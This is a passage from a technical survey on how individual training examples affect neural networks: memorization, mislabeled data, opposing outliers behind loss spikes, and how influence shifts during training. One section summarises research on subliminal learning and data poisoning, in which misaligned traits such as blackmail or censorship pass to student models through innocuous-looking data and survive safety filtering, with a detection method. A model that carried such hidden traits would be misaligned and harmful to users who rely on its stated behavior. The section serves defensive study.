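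Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in a 1953 paper on the frequencies of species, can estimate how much new data belongs to kinds that appear only once in a training set. Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs has 1,000 kinds that appear once and 400 that appear twice. The estimated share of new photographs that belong to the once-seen kinds is $2\times400/10{,}000$, or 8%. Ignoring all 1,000 kinds could therefore lower accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, while ignoring one of them would affect about one new photograph in 12,500.

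Feldman and Zhang tested the argument the same year. They trained thousands of networks, including 4,000 for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. By comparing the networks that had trained on a photograph with those that had not, they estimated its memorization score and its effect on each test photograph. Removing the most memorized photographs lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-100, they found about a thousand pairs in which a memorized training photograph clearly helped the networks classify a test photograph, usually a very similar one.

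Memorization in this sense differs from reproducing text word for word. A language model may recite a passage that appears 100 times in its training data, but removing one copy would change almost nothing. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) studied recitation by matching sequences that a model learned to recite with others that had nearly the same initial loss and nearly the same drop in loss after one training step. The two groups differed in how much of each sequence recurred in the fine-tuning data. The loss and gradient at the start of training are therefore not enough to determine whether a model will learn to recite a sequence.

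A model is also less likely to memorize something that it can work out from the input. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on texts containing random codes, either visible in the input or blacked out. It measured memorization by exposure, a logarithmic scale on which guessing gives a median of about 1. With the codes blacked out, GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure reached 13.29 by the time each code had appeared 16 times. This is the maximum score, which a code gets when the model ranks it first among 10,000 candidates. With the codes visible, the median was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. The model could predict every visible code by copying it from the input, so it did not have to learn each code from its own example.

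There is little evidence on single exposures. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) inserted stretches of data into the training data of models that forecast quantities over time. After one exposure, it detected exact copying of one of ten stretches in a model with 709 million weights and none of ten in a model with 200 million. With so few stretches, the upper limits of the 95% intervals are 45% and 31%, so the true rates could be substantial.

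Many rare examples together may also affect how a model responds to inputs that don't closely resemble any of them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They fine-tuned two language models to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. An example counted as a monofact if no other training example had the same set of chemical elements. Each training set had 10,000 examples, and the share of monofacts varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They tested the models on materials added to a public database after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched the recorded formula.

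Discoveries rose steadily with the share of monofacts, for both models. A second task, proposing edits to DNA sequences, gave the same result. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain it with Good–Turing estimation. If much of the training data appears only once, much of the subject probably remains unseen, and a model with well-calibrated probabilities will give unseen statements more weight. Their upper bound on the probability of a discovery is

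$$\text{discovery} \le \beta\,(\hat\mu + c + \text{sampling error})$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the share of monofacts, $c$ is the model's calibration error, and $\beta$ is the highest probability that any plausible unseen statement is true. The same weight also goes to false statements. If a quarter of a model's plausible new statements are true, it will produce three hallucinations for each discovery. On unseen materials from the same snapshot of the database as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations did rise together.

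When the second stage of fine-tuning lasted three or five epochs instead of one, the number of discoveries hardly depended on the share of monofacts. The extra epochs helped when there were few monofacts and hurt when there were many, which was also where calibration error had grown the most.

More monofacts usually mean more variety, so Uzunoglu and colleagues also built training sets that all drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still rose with the share of monofacts, but the gain could come partly from the combinations with more examples. Every combination has two examples when there are no monofacts, whereas at 40% monofacts, 4,000 combinations have one example each and the other 1,000 have six.

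The study compares whole training sets and does not link any discovery to a particular example, so it leaves open whether monofacts help mainly with discoveries related to them. Adding DNA examples to the materials data hinted at a wider effect, since discoveries of materials tended to rise, though not steadily, with the share of monofacts in the DNA data. Training on DNA alone had no such effect.

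### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A mislabeled example pushes the network's predictions away from the labels of similar examples. The network usually fits those similar examples first and the wrong label late, which produces the zig-zag path described earlier. Until the network fits the wrong label, the example keeps a large gradient and a high self-influence score. The network also learns rare but correctly labeled examples late, and they have large gradients and high memorization scores, so a list ranked by any one of these measures mixes mislabeled examples with rare ones.

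Their effects on close relatives differ. A small linear model shows how, and also how the difference depends on the number of relatives. Each example has one feature that it shares with its relatives and one that no other example has. The model's output for example $i$ is $f_i = s + p_i$, where $s$ is the weight of the shared feature and $p_i$ the weight of the private one. All weights start at zero, and gradient descent continues until the model fits every target. Of all the solutions that fit, it reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For $k$ examples with targets $y_i$, that solution has

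$$s = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_i y_i$$

The private weight of a new relative is still zero, so the model's output for it is $s$. In the table, all the existing relatives have target 1, and the added example has target 1 (a correct label) or −1 (an incorrect one).

| Existing relatives | Right label: change in own output | Right label: change for a new relative | Wrong label: change in own output | Wrong label: change for a new relative |
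|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.17 | −1.50 | −0.50 |
| 9 | +0.10 | +0.009 | −1.90 | −0.17 |
| 99 | +0.01 | +0.0001 | −1.99 | −0.02 |

When a training example has nine similar examples in the training data, a wrong label on it does 19 times as much harm to the prediction for a new similar example as a right label does good. When it has none, the harm and the good are equal in size, and no one can tell from the training data which label is right. Someone has to look at the example itself or find new ones like it.

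Ambiguous examples have relatives with conflicting labels. If ten relatives split evenly between 1 and −1, the shared weight is zero. Adding one more example moves the model's output on that example by 1 and its output on a new relative by 0.08, both toward the added example's label. Neither label is a mistake, and removing the examples with one label would bias the model toward the other.

In a real network, one can start by training many models on random subsets of the data and checking the predictions of those whose subsets left out the example. If these models confidently agree on another label, the given label is probably wrong. If they spread their probability over several labels, the example is more likely to be ambiguous or rare. But a rare example can look like a common class, as when an unusual dog resembles a wolf, and the models may then agree on the wrong label.

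An example's effect on its relatives is a useful second check if their labels can be trusted. A rare but correct example should lower their loss, and a mislabeled one should raise it. The speed of forgetting is a third kind of evidence. Maini and colleagues found that networks forgot mislabeled examples faster than rare ones when training continued on different data.

### Groups that pull in opposite directions

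Two groups of correctly labeled examples can also work against each other. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, tracked the loss on every CIFAR-10 photograph while training a ResNet-18 image classifier on the whole dataset at each step. They picked out the photographs whose loss had just risen or fallen the most, then sorted them into groups by eye. One pair of groups was planes against a bright blue sky and other things against the same kind of sky. Another was cars and trucks, both with prominent wheels and headlights. In text, one pair was passages with a colon before "the" and passages with a colon before a line break.

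The two groups in each pair share a feature that strongly affects the network's output, so a step that lowers the loss on one group raises it by a similar amount on the other. Both groups had much larger gradients and much higher curvature than random photographs. This is partly because Rosenfeld and Risteski chose photographs whose loss changed a lot, and such photographs usually have large gradients.

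Their toy model follows the weights along a single direction, which they call "sky = plane". Moving one way makes the network predict "plane" whenever it detects sky, and moving the other way does the reverse. Early in training, the weights quickly reach the balance point between the two groups, at the bottom of a valley in the loss. They then move along the valley floor as the network learns better features, but the network's response to sky also grows. This makes the valley's sides steeper, until each step overshoots the balance point by more than the last.

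A version with one weight shows the arithmetic. Let the output for a photograph with sky be $a\,s$, where $a$ is the strength of the sky feature and $s$ is its weight. Planes have target 1, other things have target −1, and the loss is half the squared error. Each group makes up 1% of the data, and the rest does not depend on $s$. At $s=0$ the average gradients of the two groups are $-a$ and $+a$, which cancel. The curvatures, $a^2$ each, add up instead. With a learning rate of 1, a step multiplies $s$ by

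$$1 - 0.02\,a^2$$

If $a$ is below 10, the weight settles at zero. At $a=10.5$, each step multiplies the weight by −1.205, so it changes sign and grows in magnitude by about a fifth. The table starts from $s=0.01$.

| Step | Output for sky | Loss on planes | Loss on other things | Share of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
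| 11 | −0.82 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 4.37 | 5.69 | 14.44 | 0.201 |

For the first ten steps, the average loss over the whole dataset hardly changes while the two groups' losses move far apart. The average then spikes. According to Rosenfeld and Risteski, a spike ends when the network reduces its response to sky, which flattens the valley, or when the weights jump to another region.

The toy model also predicts that removing one photograph would make almost no difference. Removing both groups would eliminate the curvature in this direction, and with it the spike. Removing only the photographs of other things would halve the curvature, so training would be stable, but the model would then predict "plane" for every photograph with sky.

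Rosenfeld and Risteski tested their account by showing ResNet-18 a plain sky-colored image during training. As expected, the predicted probabilities first settled and then swung back and forth. The same pattern appeared with other architectures and settings, with small batches and in language models, though the groups differed. These results are good evidence that the groups exist and that their losses oscillate before a spike. The evidence that they cause the spikes is weaker, and Rosenfeld and Risteski present the link to unstable training as a conjecture. Training without both groups would test it more directly.

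They also give no formal definition of an outlier, and opposing groups appeared even in data where nothing looks unusual. In that experiment, a small network fitted a smooth curve to evenly spaced points, and the groups formed among neighboring points at one end of the curve. Whether an example belongs to such a group therefore depends on the network as well as the data. Large effects that cancel on average also occur in other settings. For example, the worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, though that finding does not test the explanation of loss spikes.

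### Signals spread over many examples

A trait can also pass into a model through examples that do not visibly show it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which a teacher model with a preference for owls produced sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, compared with both the original model and a student fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher without that preference. Preferences for other animals and for trees passed on in the same way, as did misaligned behavior. Traits also passed on through computer code and written reasoning.

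*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely route from teacher to student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a network's internal activations to change its behavior. In two open models, a single steering vector mediated most of the effect. Adding it to the teacher had about the same effect as the prompt that gave the teacher its preference, and fine-tuning taught the student a similar vector. On this account, each number sequence in the training data pushes the student slightly in that vector's direction, and the pushes add up.

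Such a signal can be clear across a dataset even when it can't be seen in any single example. Suppose the push along the trait's direction averages 0.05 in the affected data and 0 in clean data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Then 52% of the affected examples push toward the trait, compared with 50% of the clean ones, so no single example looks suspicious. But with 10,000 examples of each type, the difference between the two averages is 3.5 times its standard error. A filter that cannot detect the direction and removes a tenth of the examples leaves nine tenths of the total push.

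A test for spread-out signals therefore has to compare datasets. One computes the average gradient for a suspect dataset and subtracts the average for a similar clean one. Differences peculiar to single examples mostly cancel, leaving the direction in which the suspect data as a whole pushes the model. The last step is to find out which behavior that direction promotes.

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *GhostBusters*, studied this problem using pairs of poisoned and clean datasets from earlier research on hidden traits. Their method, GradDiff, identified the poisoned trait without a prior guess about what it was. Such pairs are convenient for testing, but someone auditing a real model may have no clean dataset to compare with. The paper also cites earlier work in which student models inherited a teacher's negative emotion, blackmail or political censorship even after researchers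 had removed the documents that obviously showed the trait.

*why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* lists possible reasons why filtering fine-tuning data fails to keep a trait out of a model. One is that the data as a whole fits a particular kind of assistant, even after filtering. Another is that the model learned about that assistant during pretraining, so fine-tuning data that merely identifies the model as that assistant also gives it the trait.

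### Separate kinds or a continuum

Whether an example acts as typical, rare or mislabeled depends on how many relatives it has and whether their labels agree with its own. In the linear model with shared and private features, a correct example changes its own output by 1 if it has no relatives and by 0.01 if it has 99. As relatives are added, the example goes from memorized to replaceable with no sharp boundary, even though its own content stays the same.

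Real networks show the same shift as datasets grow. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) studied language models that restore corrupted text. With little training data, they restored training passages perfectly but failed on new ones. As the training set grew, the two success rates converged. In the datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues, the output for the plane against a blue sky depends noticeably on individual training images of similar planes only when each network trains on a small part of CIFAR-10.

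Model size can also change an example's class. Without the private features, the linear model has only the weight $s$ and can't memorize anything. If nine relatives have target 1 and one mislabeled example has target −1, this smaller model outputs 0.8 for all ten. The mislabeled example goes from fitted late to never learned, although it harms new relatives about as much as before (−0.20 instead of −0.17). *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* reports that the forecasting model with 709 million weights needed about ten times as many exposures as pretraining provides to memorize a stretch of data, and the one with 46 million needed 20 to 40 times as many. The larger model could therefore memorize a stretch that appears 15 times when the smaller one does not.

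Opposing outliers and spread-out signals don't fit on this scale, because they are properties of groups. A photograph of a plane against the sky can be replaceable, since many others resemble it, and still belong to a group that causes a loss spike. A sequence of numbers can be ordinary and still contribute to a model's preference for owls. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same group of examples can also have little effect in one training set and a strong effect in another, depending on the rest of the data.

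The labels in the next table are therefore safer to apply to an example's role in a particular model and dataset than to the example itself. No single column is enough to identify that role. For instance, rare and mislabeled examples have similar gradient lengths, and removing one example has almost no effect in three of the six rows. The group-removal effects listed for opposing outliers are predictions of the toy model.

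| Role | Learning record | Gradient | Removing it alone | Removing its group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Right early and rarely forgotten | Short after early training, similar to many others | Almost no change | The model does worse on everything of that kind |
| Rare but correct | Learned late, forgotten slowly on new data | Long until fitted, similar to few others | It and its close relatives get worse | The model loses a rare kind; losing many such kinds lowers test accuracy |
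| Mislabeled | Learned late or never, forgotten fast on new data | Long until fitted, opposed to its relatives | Its prediction returns to the true label, and its relatives improve slightly | Test accuracy usually rises |
| Ambiguous | Confidence varies, or the loss stays high | Long, with relatives on both sides | Its prediction returns to a split between labels | The model may become overconfident or biased toward one label |
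| Opposing outlier | Loss swings up as the other group's swings down | Very long, but the two groups cancel | Almost no change | Without both groups, less curvature and fewer spikes; without one, a bias toward the other's label |
| Part of a spread-out signal | Nothing unusual | A tiny component in a direction common to the whole dataset | No detectable change | The trait can survive the removal of the examples that obviously show it |

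## Finding out when in training an example matters

The roles in that table describe a whole run, but an example's effect can also change during training. Both the step at which the network trains on the example and the later step at which someone measures the effect matter. In the experiment by Speck and Shepard, a passage had a clear effect about 50 steps after the network trained on it but no detectable effect at the end of the run. Researchers who study influence over time choose these steps differently, and they reach different answers about which part of training matters most.

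### Effects within a window

Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, estimate an example's effect over any chosen stretch of a run. As Hara and colleagues did, they compare the actual run with an otherwise identical one that leaves the example out. Write $G_t$ for the gap between the two runs at step $t$, meaning the query's loss without the example minus its loss with it. The score for the window from step $t_1$ to step $t_2$ is the change in that gap:

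$$\text{score} = G_{t_2} - G_{t_1}$$

The gap is zero before training starts, so the scores of successive windows add up to the example's effect on the finished model. The method estimates the gaps by unrolling backward from the window's start and end, so it needs no second training run.

Because the comparison run leaves the example out from the start, not just during the window, a window can have a large score even if none of its batches contain the example. In the earlier two-weight model, where 50 later steps undo the first one, the gap is 0.095 after the first step and 0.001 at the end. The example scores 0.095 for the first step and −0.094 for the other 50. The negative score means that its benefit wore off, not that it did new harm.

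Xu and Wu checked their estimates against leave-one-out retraining, using small models that sort items into two classes. The correlation reached 0.99 for logistic regression. On handwritten digits, a network with two layers of eight units gave correlations of at least 0.9, compared with about 0.3 for influence functions. These comparisons treated the whole run as one window, so they do not test the scores for shorter windows. Errors can build up from the first step to the window's end, so a late window is not necessarily easier to estimate.

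They also ran a test that used only retraining. For each of 256 random training examples, they retrained the model for one epoch without that example and recorded the change in loss. Repeating this for 20 epochs gave each example a series of 20 effects. They rescaled the effects within each epoch, fitted a straight line to each series and sorted the examples into four groups. The table gives the average percentage of examples in each group for five of the ten combinations of model and dataset. Adult is a set of census records for predicting income.

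| Model | Dataset | Stable | Early | Late | Fluctuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adult | 65 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| Small network | Adult | 98 | under 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | Digits | 80 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Small network | Digits | 67 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 84 | under 1 | 12 | 4 |

Stable examples were the majority in all ten settings, but the shares varied a lot between runs. For the convolutional network, the late group averaged 12% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over 16 seeds. Xu and Wu conclude that the pattern depends more on the data than on the model, but on the Adult dataset, changing the model raised the stable share from 65% to 98%.

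The effects of all examples shrank as the models converged, and the rescaling removed that trend, so a "stable" example is one whose effect stayed about the same relative to the others. A straight-line fit can also miss an example whose effect peaks in the middle of training.

Xu and Wu ranked the examples by their window scores early in training and again late in training. On the digits, the rank correlation between the two stages was 0.15 for logistic regression and 0.18 for the small network. On a set of newsgroup posts, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.57. An early ranking can therefore predict the late one fairly well on some datasets and hardly at all on others.

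### From clean to noisy labels

Zhang and Zhang (2021) had already found a change of this kind in data with wrong labels, in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They studied very wide two-layer networks, whose output at every moment of training can be approximated using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. This gives a formula for the effect that removing an example would have at any point in training, without retraining the network.

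One experiment used 5,000 photographs of cars and planes and 5,000 images of the digits 7 and 9, with 40% of the labels flipped in each set. It tracked which training images were most influential for 1,000 test images during training. At first, most of these influential images had correct labels. Later, images with flipped labels dominated, and their influence gradually declined after the model had fitted those labels.

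This fits the zig-zag path that Ren and colleagues described, in which a mislabeled example's neighbors outweigh it at first. Zhang and Zhang also use it to explain why stopping early can prevent overfitting: training ends before the wrong labels have had most of their effect. Their approximation holds the similarity between inputs fixed, but ordinary networks change it as they learn new features.

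If wrong labels gain influence later in training, late windows should be better for finding them. Xu and Wu tested this on images of the digits 1 and 7. They flipped 25 labels and counted how many appeared among the 25 examples ranked most harmful. For a convolutional network, the average was 18.4 using the first epoch and 23.6 using the last. The smaller network also did better with the last epoch, but logistic regression did not always. With 51 flipped labels, its average fell from 47.9 using the first epoch to 42.9 using the last.

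### Later examples wear an effect away

Xu and Wu's windows measure the effect at the end of each window. Wang and colleagues instead remove an example from one step and measure the effect on the finished model. Their method, data value embedding, uses the unrolling formula but replaces each batch's Hessian with a sum built from the gradients of its examples. The estimated change in the final weights from removing example $z$ at step $s$ is then

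$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\, g_z(s) - \eta_s \sum_{t>s}\,\sum_{u\in B_t} \big(g_u(t)\cdot g_z(s)\big)\, e_t(u)$$

This version sums the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. The inner product of $e_s(z)$ with the query's gradient at the end of training estimates the example's effect on the query.

The first term is the update the example itself produces. The second subtracts an amount for each later example $u$ whose gradient overlaps with that of $z$. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about quantum computing. If many similar passages come later, the first one makes little difference to the final model, because the others would have taught the model the same thing. The passage keeps more of its influence if few similar ones follow.

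Suppose three copies of an example come one after another, each with a gradient $g$ of length 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The last copy has $e = 0.1g$, the second $0.09g$ and the first $0.081g$. A later example with gradient $-g$ would reduce the effect just as much as a copy would, because both the inner product and $e_t(u)$ change sign.

This loss of influence is different from forgetting. The finished model may fully retain the material in an early passage, even though removing that passage from training would change nothing.

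The formula uses the embeddings of all later examples, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backward, using compressed gradients saved during training. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, it processed about 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, which has to recompute every gradient at the final weights.

Wang and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining a small network on handwritten digits for three epochs. The estimates ranked the examples well, whether the researchers removed each one from only the last epoch or from all three. But removing an example from the last epoch is an easy test of timing, because the error can grow over only the few steps that remain. The method also assumes SGD when the run used Adam, and Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch can make estimates much worse.

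For the larger model, which they trained on 1% of the Pile (the text collection behind Pythia), average influence went through three stages:

- It was very high for a short time at the start, while the loss fell quickly.
- It was low for a long stretch from the early to the middle part of the run.
- It then rose gradually until the end.

An example's influence seems to depend on the size of its gradient and on how many steps come after it. Gradients are much larger at the start, so the first examples make large changes that later, smaller updates only partly undo. After that, gradients are more similar in size, and influence depends mostly on the number of steps remaining. For example, suppose a run has 300 steps, each step removes 1% of what remains of every earlier change, and the gradients in the first three steps are five times as large as the rest. If an example at the last step has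 an effect of 1, an example at step 3 has an effect of 0.25, one at step 4 has 0.05 and one at step 150 has 0.22.

The reported curve shows influence divided by the learning rate. Most language-model runs start with a low learning rate, raise it quickly and then lower it toward the end. In such a run, removing an example from the start or the end would matter less, relative to removing one from the middle, than the curve suggests.

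The low stretch also showed up for a single passage. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of a war ranked as more influential than the video-game passage itself. After the second and third epochs, the video-game passage ranked first. They explain that the network had seen it during the low stretch of the first epoch, so later training in that epoch had removed much of its effect.

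They then used the three stages to decide when to select data. At each step, the selection method prioritizes examples whose gradients point the same way as those of a validation batch. This takes a lot of extra computation. Selecting only during the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement of selecting throughout. Selecting during the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave nearly all of it. This is useful evidence about stages of training, but it does not show that the scores of single examples are right, because it involves thousands of batches.

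### Peaks and sign changes at transitions

Networks often learn in stages, with sudden changes between them. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee and colleagues study what happens to influence at those changes. They need a measure that works at any checkpoint, including ones far from a minimum, where ordinary influence functions break down. They use the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over many:

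$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i\,\ell_i(w)\Big)\,\varphi(w)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\beta_i$ is the weight given to that example (normally 1), and $\varphi$ is the distribution before any data. Sets of weights with a low loss are more likely. Raising $\beta_i$ slightly shifts the distribution toward weights that do well on example $i$, and the average loss on example $j$ changes at the rate

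$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\ell_j]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

If the weights that do well on $i$ also tend to do well on $j$, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, meaning $i$ helps $j$. Leave-one-out effects use the opposite sign convention.

To estimate the covariance, one starts at a checkpoint and takes many small gradient steps with added noise and a penalty that keeps the weights nearby. One records the losses on both examples at every step and computes their covariance across the steps. This requires no Hessian, but each set of examples needs its own sampling. Lee and colleagues chose the method because they wanted to study many checkpoints and relatively few examples.

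Now suppose the network is changing from one solution, $U$, to another, $V$. The distribution puts a share $\pi_U$ of its probability near the first and $\pi_V$ near the second. Let $C_U$ and $C_V$ be the covariances within each solution, and let $m$ with the matching labels be the average losses. A standard result about covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \pi_U C_U + \pi_V C_V + \pi_U\pi_V\,(m_i^U-m_i^V)(m_j^U-m_j^V)$$

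The last term exists only during the transition and is largest when the two shares are equal. In the next table, $C_U$ is 0.10 and $C_V$ is −0.05. The loss on $i$ falls from 2 to 1 in the transition, and the loss on $j$ either also falls from 2 to 1 or rises from 1 to 2.

| Share at the new solution | Influence if $j$'s loss also falls | Influence if $j$'s loss rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
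| 0.1 | −0.175 | +0.005 |
| 0.5 | −0.275 | +0.225 |
| 0.9 | −0.055 | +0.125 |
| 1 | +0.050 | +0.050 |

In both columns, the influence ends with the opposite sign because the two solutions have different covariances. It also peaks halfway through, when example $i$ helps or harms $j$ most. The peak is highest for pairs of examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions, so one could use it to find the examples that characterize a transition.

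An ordinary training run has only one set of weights at a time, so it is never split between two solutions in this way. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the theory and ordinary training is the main gap in their account, so they tested the theory's predictions by experiment.

### When "dog" helps "sparrow"

The first test used a network simple enough to analyze exactly. It learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It has two layers, 50 hidden units and no nonlinear functions, and its weights start close to zero. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, so this one learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

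While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow", since both are animals. When it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" harms its performance on "sparrow" by pushing the output for both toward the features of a mammal. The harm peaks around the time the network's internal representations of mammals and birds split.

Lee and colleagues retrained the network without "dog" and found the same pattern in the loss on the other items. An exact formula for this network also gave that pattern. The match with the sampled covariances is weaker evidence, because Lee and colleagues plotted the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining.

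Leaving out "dog" for the whole run does not show when in training it had its effect. It was therefore left out for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 epochs. Removing "dog" harmed "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. "Sparrow" was most sensitive to the removal earlier in training, as expected if the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

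These tests measured the loss during those 100 epochs. The network later trains on "dog" again, so the difference may have disappeared by the end of the run. The tests are good evidence that timing changes an example's effect on learning, but they do not show that timing changes the finished model.

### Induction patterns in Pythia

The next tests used a Pythia model with 14 million weights and measured influence between single tokens. One type of token was part of an induction pattern, meaning the same two tokens had already occurred together earlier in the text. For example, if a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later has "Ada" again, the model can predict "Lovelace" from the first mention.

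Influence among these tokens strengthened from around step 128 until about step 30,000, then weakened. Earlier research had found similar timing for the mechanism that Pythia models use to complete such patterns. The influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training but soon became harmful, as the model learned to tell them apart. For these tests, Lee and colleagues used the correlation between losses instead of the covariance, so the scores show how consistently two losses move together, not by how much.

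Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show a sudden change, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences had any tokens in common, so their second halves shared only the fact that they were repetitions. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply around when the model learned to use repetition, while influence between the first halves hardly changed.

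They also tried to change when the model learned the ability. In a model with 3 million weights, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps. Each run used a different 500-step window but the same initial weights and data order. In the early windows, when the losses on these tokens did not yet move together, the larger loss delayed the ability or prevented it from forming properly. In the window from step 2,000 to 2,500, it had little effect on the speed of learning. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it sped up learning, so that the model had the ability by about step 5,000 instead of step 7,000.

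This is better evidence of causation than a curve of influence scores. But each window had only one run, and Kwok and colleagues found that even tiny disturbances early in training can make runs diverge. Repeating the test with several seeds would show how much of the delay came from the timing of the induction tokens and how much came from disturbing the run at all.

The influence scores do not depend on when the run trained on an example. Researchers can compute them for text the model hasn't seen yet, to estimate how the model would respond to seeing it for the first time. A peak at step 30,000 therefore means the model was most sensitive to such text at that point, not that the text it saw then had the greatest effect on the finished model.

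### Progress toward the final weights

All these methods need a query, and the choice of query can affect the answer. Nishida and colleagues avoid that choice by measuring how far each example moves the model toward the weights it has at the end of the run. With $w_T$ for those weights and $\Delta_t$ for the update at step $t$, the contribution of a batch is the fall in squared distance:

$$\lVert w_T-w_t\rVert^2-\lVert w_T-w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t\cdot(w_T-w_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

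If an example contributes $\Delta_{t,k}$ to the update, its share of the batch's contribution is $2\,\Delta_{t,k}\cdot(w_T-w_t)-\Delta_{t,k}\cdot\Delta_t$. The shares add up to the batch's contribution. Suppose a model has one weight, which is now 0 and will end at 1, and two examples push it by 0.3 and −0.1. The squared distance to the final value falls from 1 to 0.64, a drop of 0.36. The first example's share is 0.54 and the second's is −0.18, which add up to 0.36.

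Nishida and colleagues used the public checkpoints and sampled 1,000 of the examples that the model trained on between one checkpoint and the next. For Pythia with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. The share of examples with a negative contribution was at most about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps, then rose to about 6% by step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end. Nishida and colleagues call these examples opponents because they oppose the movement toward the final weights, not the prediction for a query.

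Difficult text contributed most in the middle of training. The examples were divided into five equal groups by how badly a large, fully trained model predicted them. The hardest group's share of the rescaled contributions rose from about 20% early in training to 25% in the middle, while the easiest group's share fell from 20% to 15%. Early and late in training, the five groups contributed about equally.

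The subject of the text mattered too. In the first half of training, the examples that contributed least included many about science and computing, such as a page of formal logic and a website menu in HTML. Later, literature became more common among the lowest contributors, and science and computing among the highest. Developers of some recent language models already add more mathematics and code late in training. Nishida and colleagues see support for this practice in their results, though they did not test it by changing the data.

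The shift from literature to technical text was not consistent across model sizes. Among the lowest contributors, it appeared in models with at least 410 million weights, but in the two smallest models technical text became more common near the end of training. Among the highest contributors, the mix of text did not change in the same direction across the six sizes. The model with 160 million weights also had two peaks in average contribution, one early and one late. For a given size, the patterns were mostly similar across seeds, except in one run where training failed.

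The estimate from checkpoints is least reliable early in training. Nishida and colleagues retrained a small model over three stretches of its training run and compared the estimates with exact contributions. The correlation was 0.62 for the stretch starting at step 1,000, 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000.

They also replaced the final weights with those from an earlier checkpoint. The rankings hardly changed when the target was the checkpoint from step 140,000, but with the one from step 30,000, the average rank correlation with the original scores was −0.55. Much of this reversal is unsurprising, because four of the five stretches they tested came after step 30,000, when moving toward that checkpoint means going backward. But it shows that the measure ranks examples relative to where this particular run ended up, not by how useful they were in general.

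### Which stage matters most

These results seem to conflict because the methods measure different things, as the next table shows. In Wang and colleagues' curve, influence is lowest in the middle of training, before the later rise begins, while Nishida and colleagues find that the average contribution is highest in the middle.

| Method | What changes | Where the effect is measured | When it is largest |
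|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu's retraining test | One example is missing for one epoch | Loss after that epoch | Early, since effects shrink as the model converges |
| Data value embedding | One example is missing from one step | Query's loss at the end of the run | At the start and the end, per unit of learning rate |
| Bayesian influence function | One example gets slightly more weight | Another example's loss near one checkpoint | At transitions, which differ between pairs |
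| Progress toward the final weights | Nothing; each update's progress is divided among its examples | Distance to the final weights | Around step 40,000 of 143,000 |

Two of these measures can rank the same examples completely differently. When the two-weight model trains on 50 copies of one example, the first copy covers about a fifth of the squared distance to the final weights and the last covers almost none, although removing either has the same effect on the finished model. An example's contribution to the distance is large when the weights are still far from their final values, and it has to shrink near the end because little distance is left.

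Distance in weights also may not correspond to behavior, as Speck and Shepard's experiment showed. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When they used a version of TracIn to replace distance with the loss on held-out text from one subject, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to technical text. The growing share of opponents is therefore not evidence that late training data harms the model.

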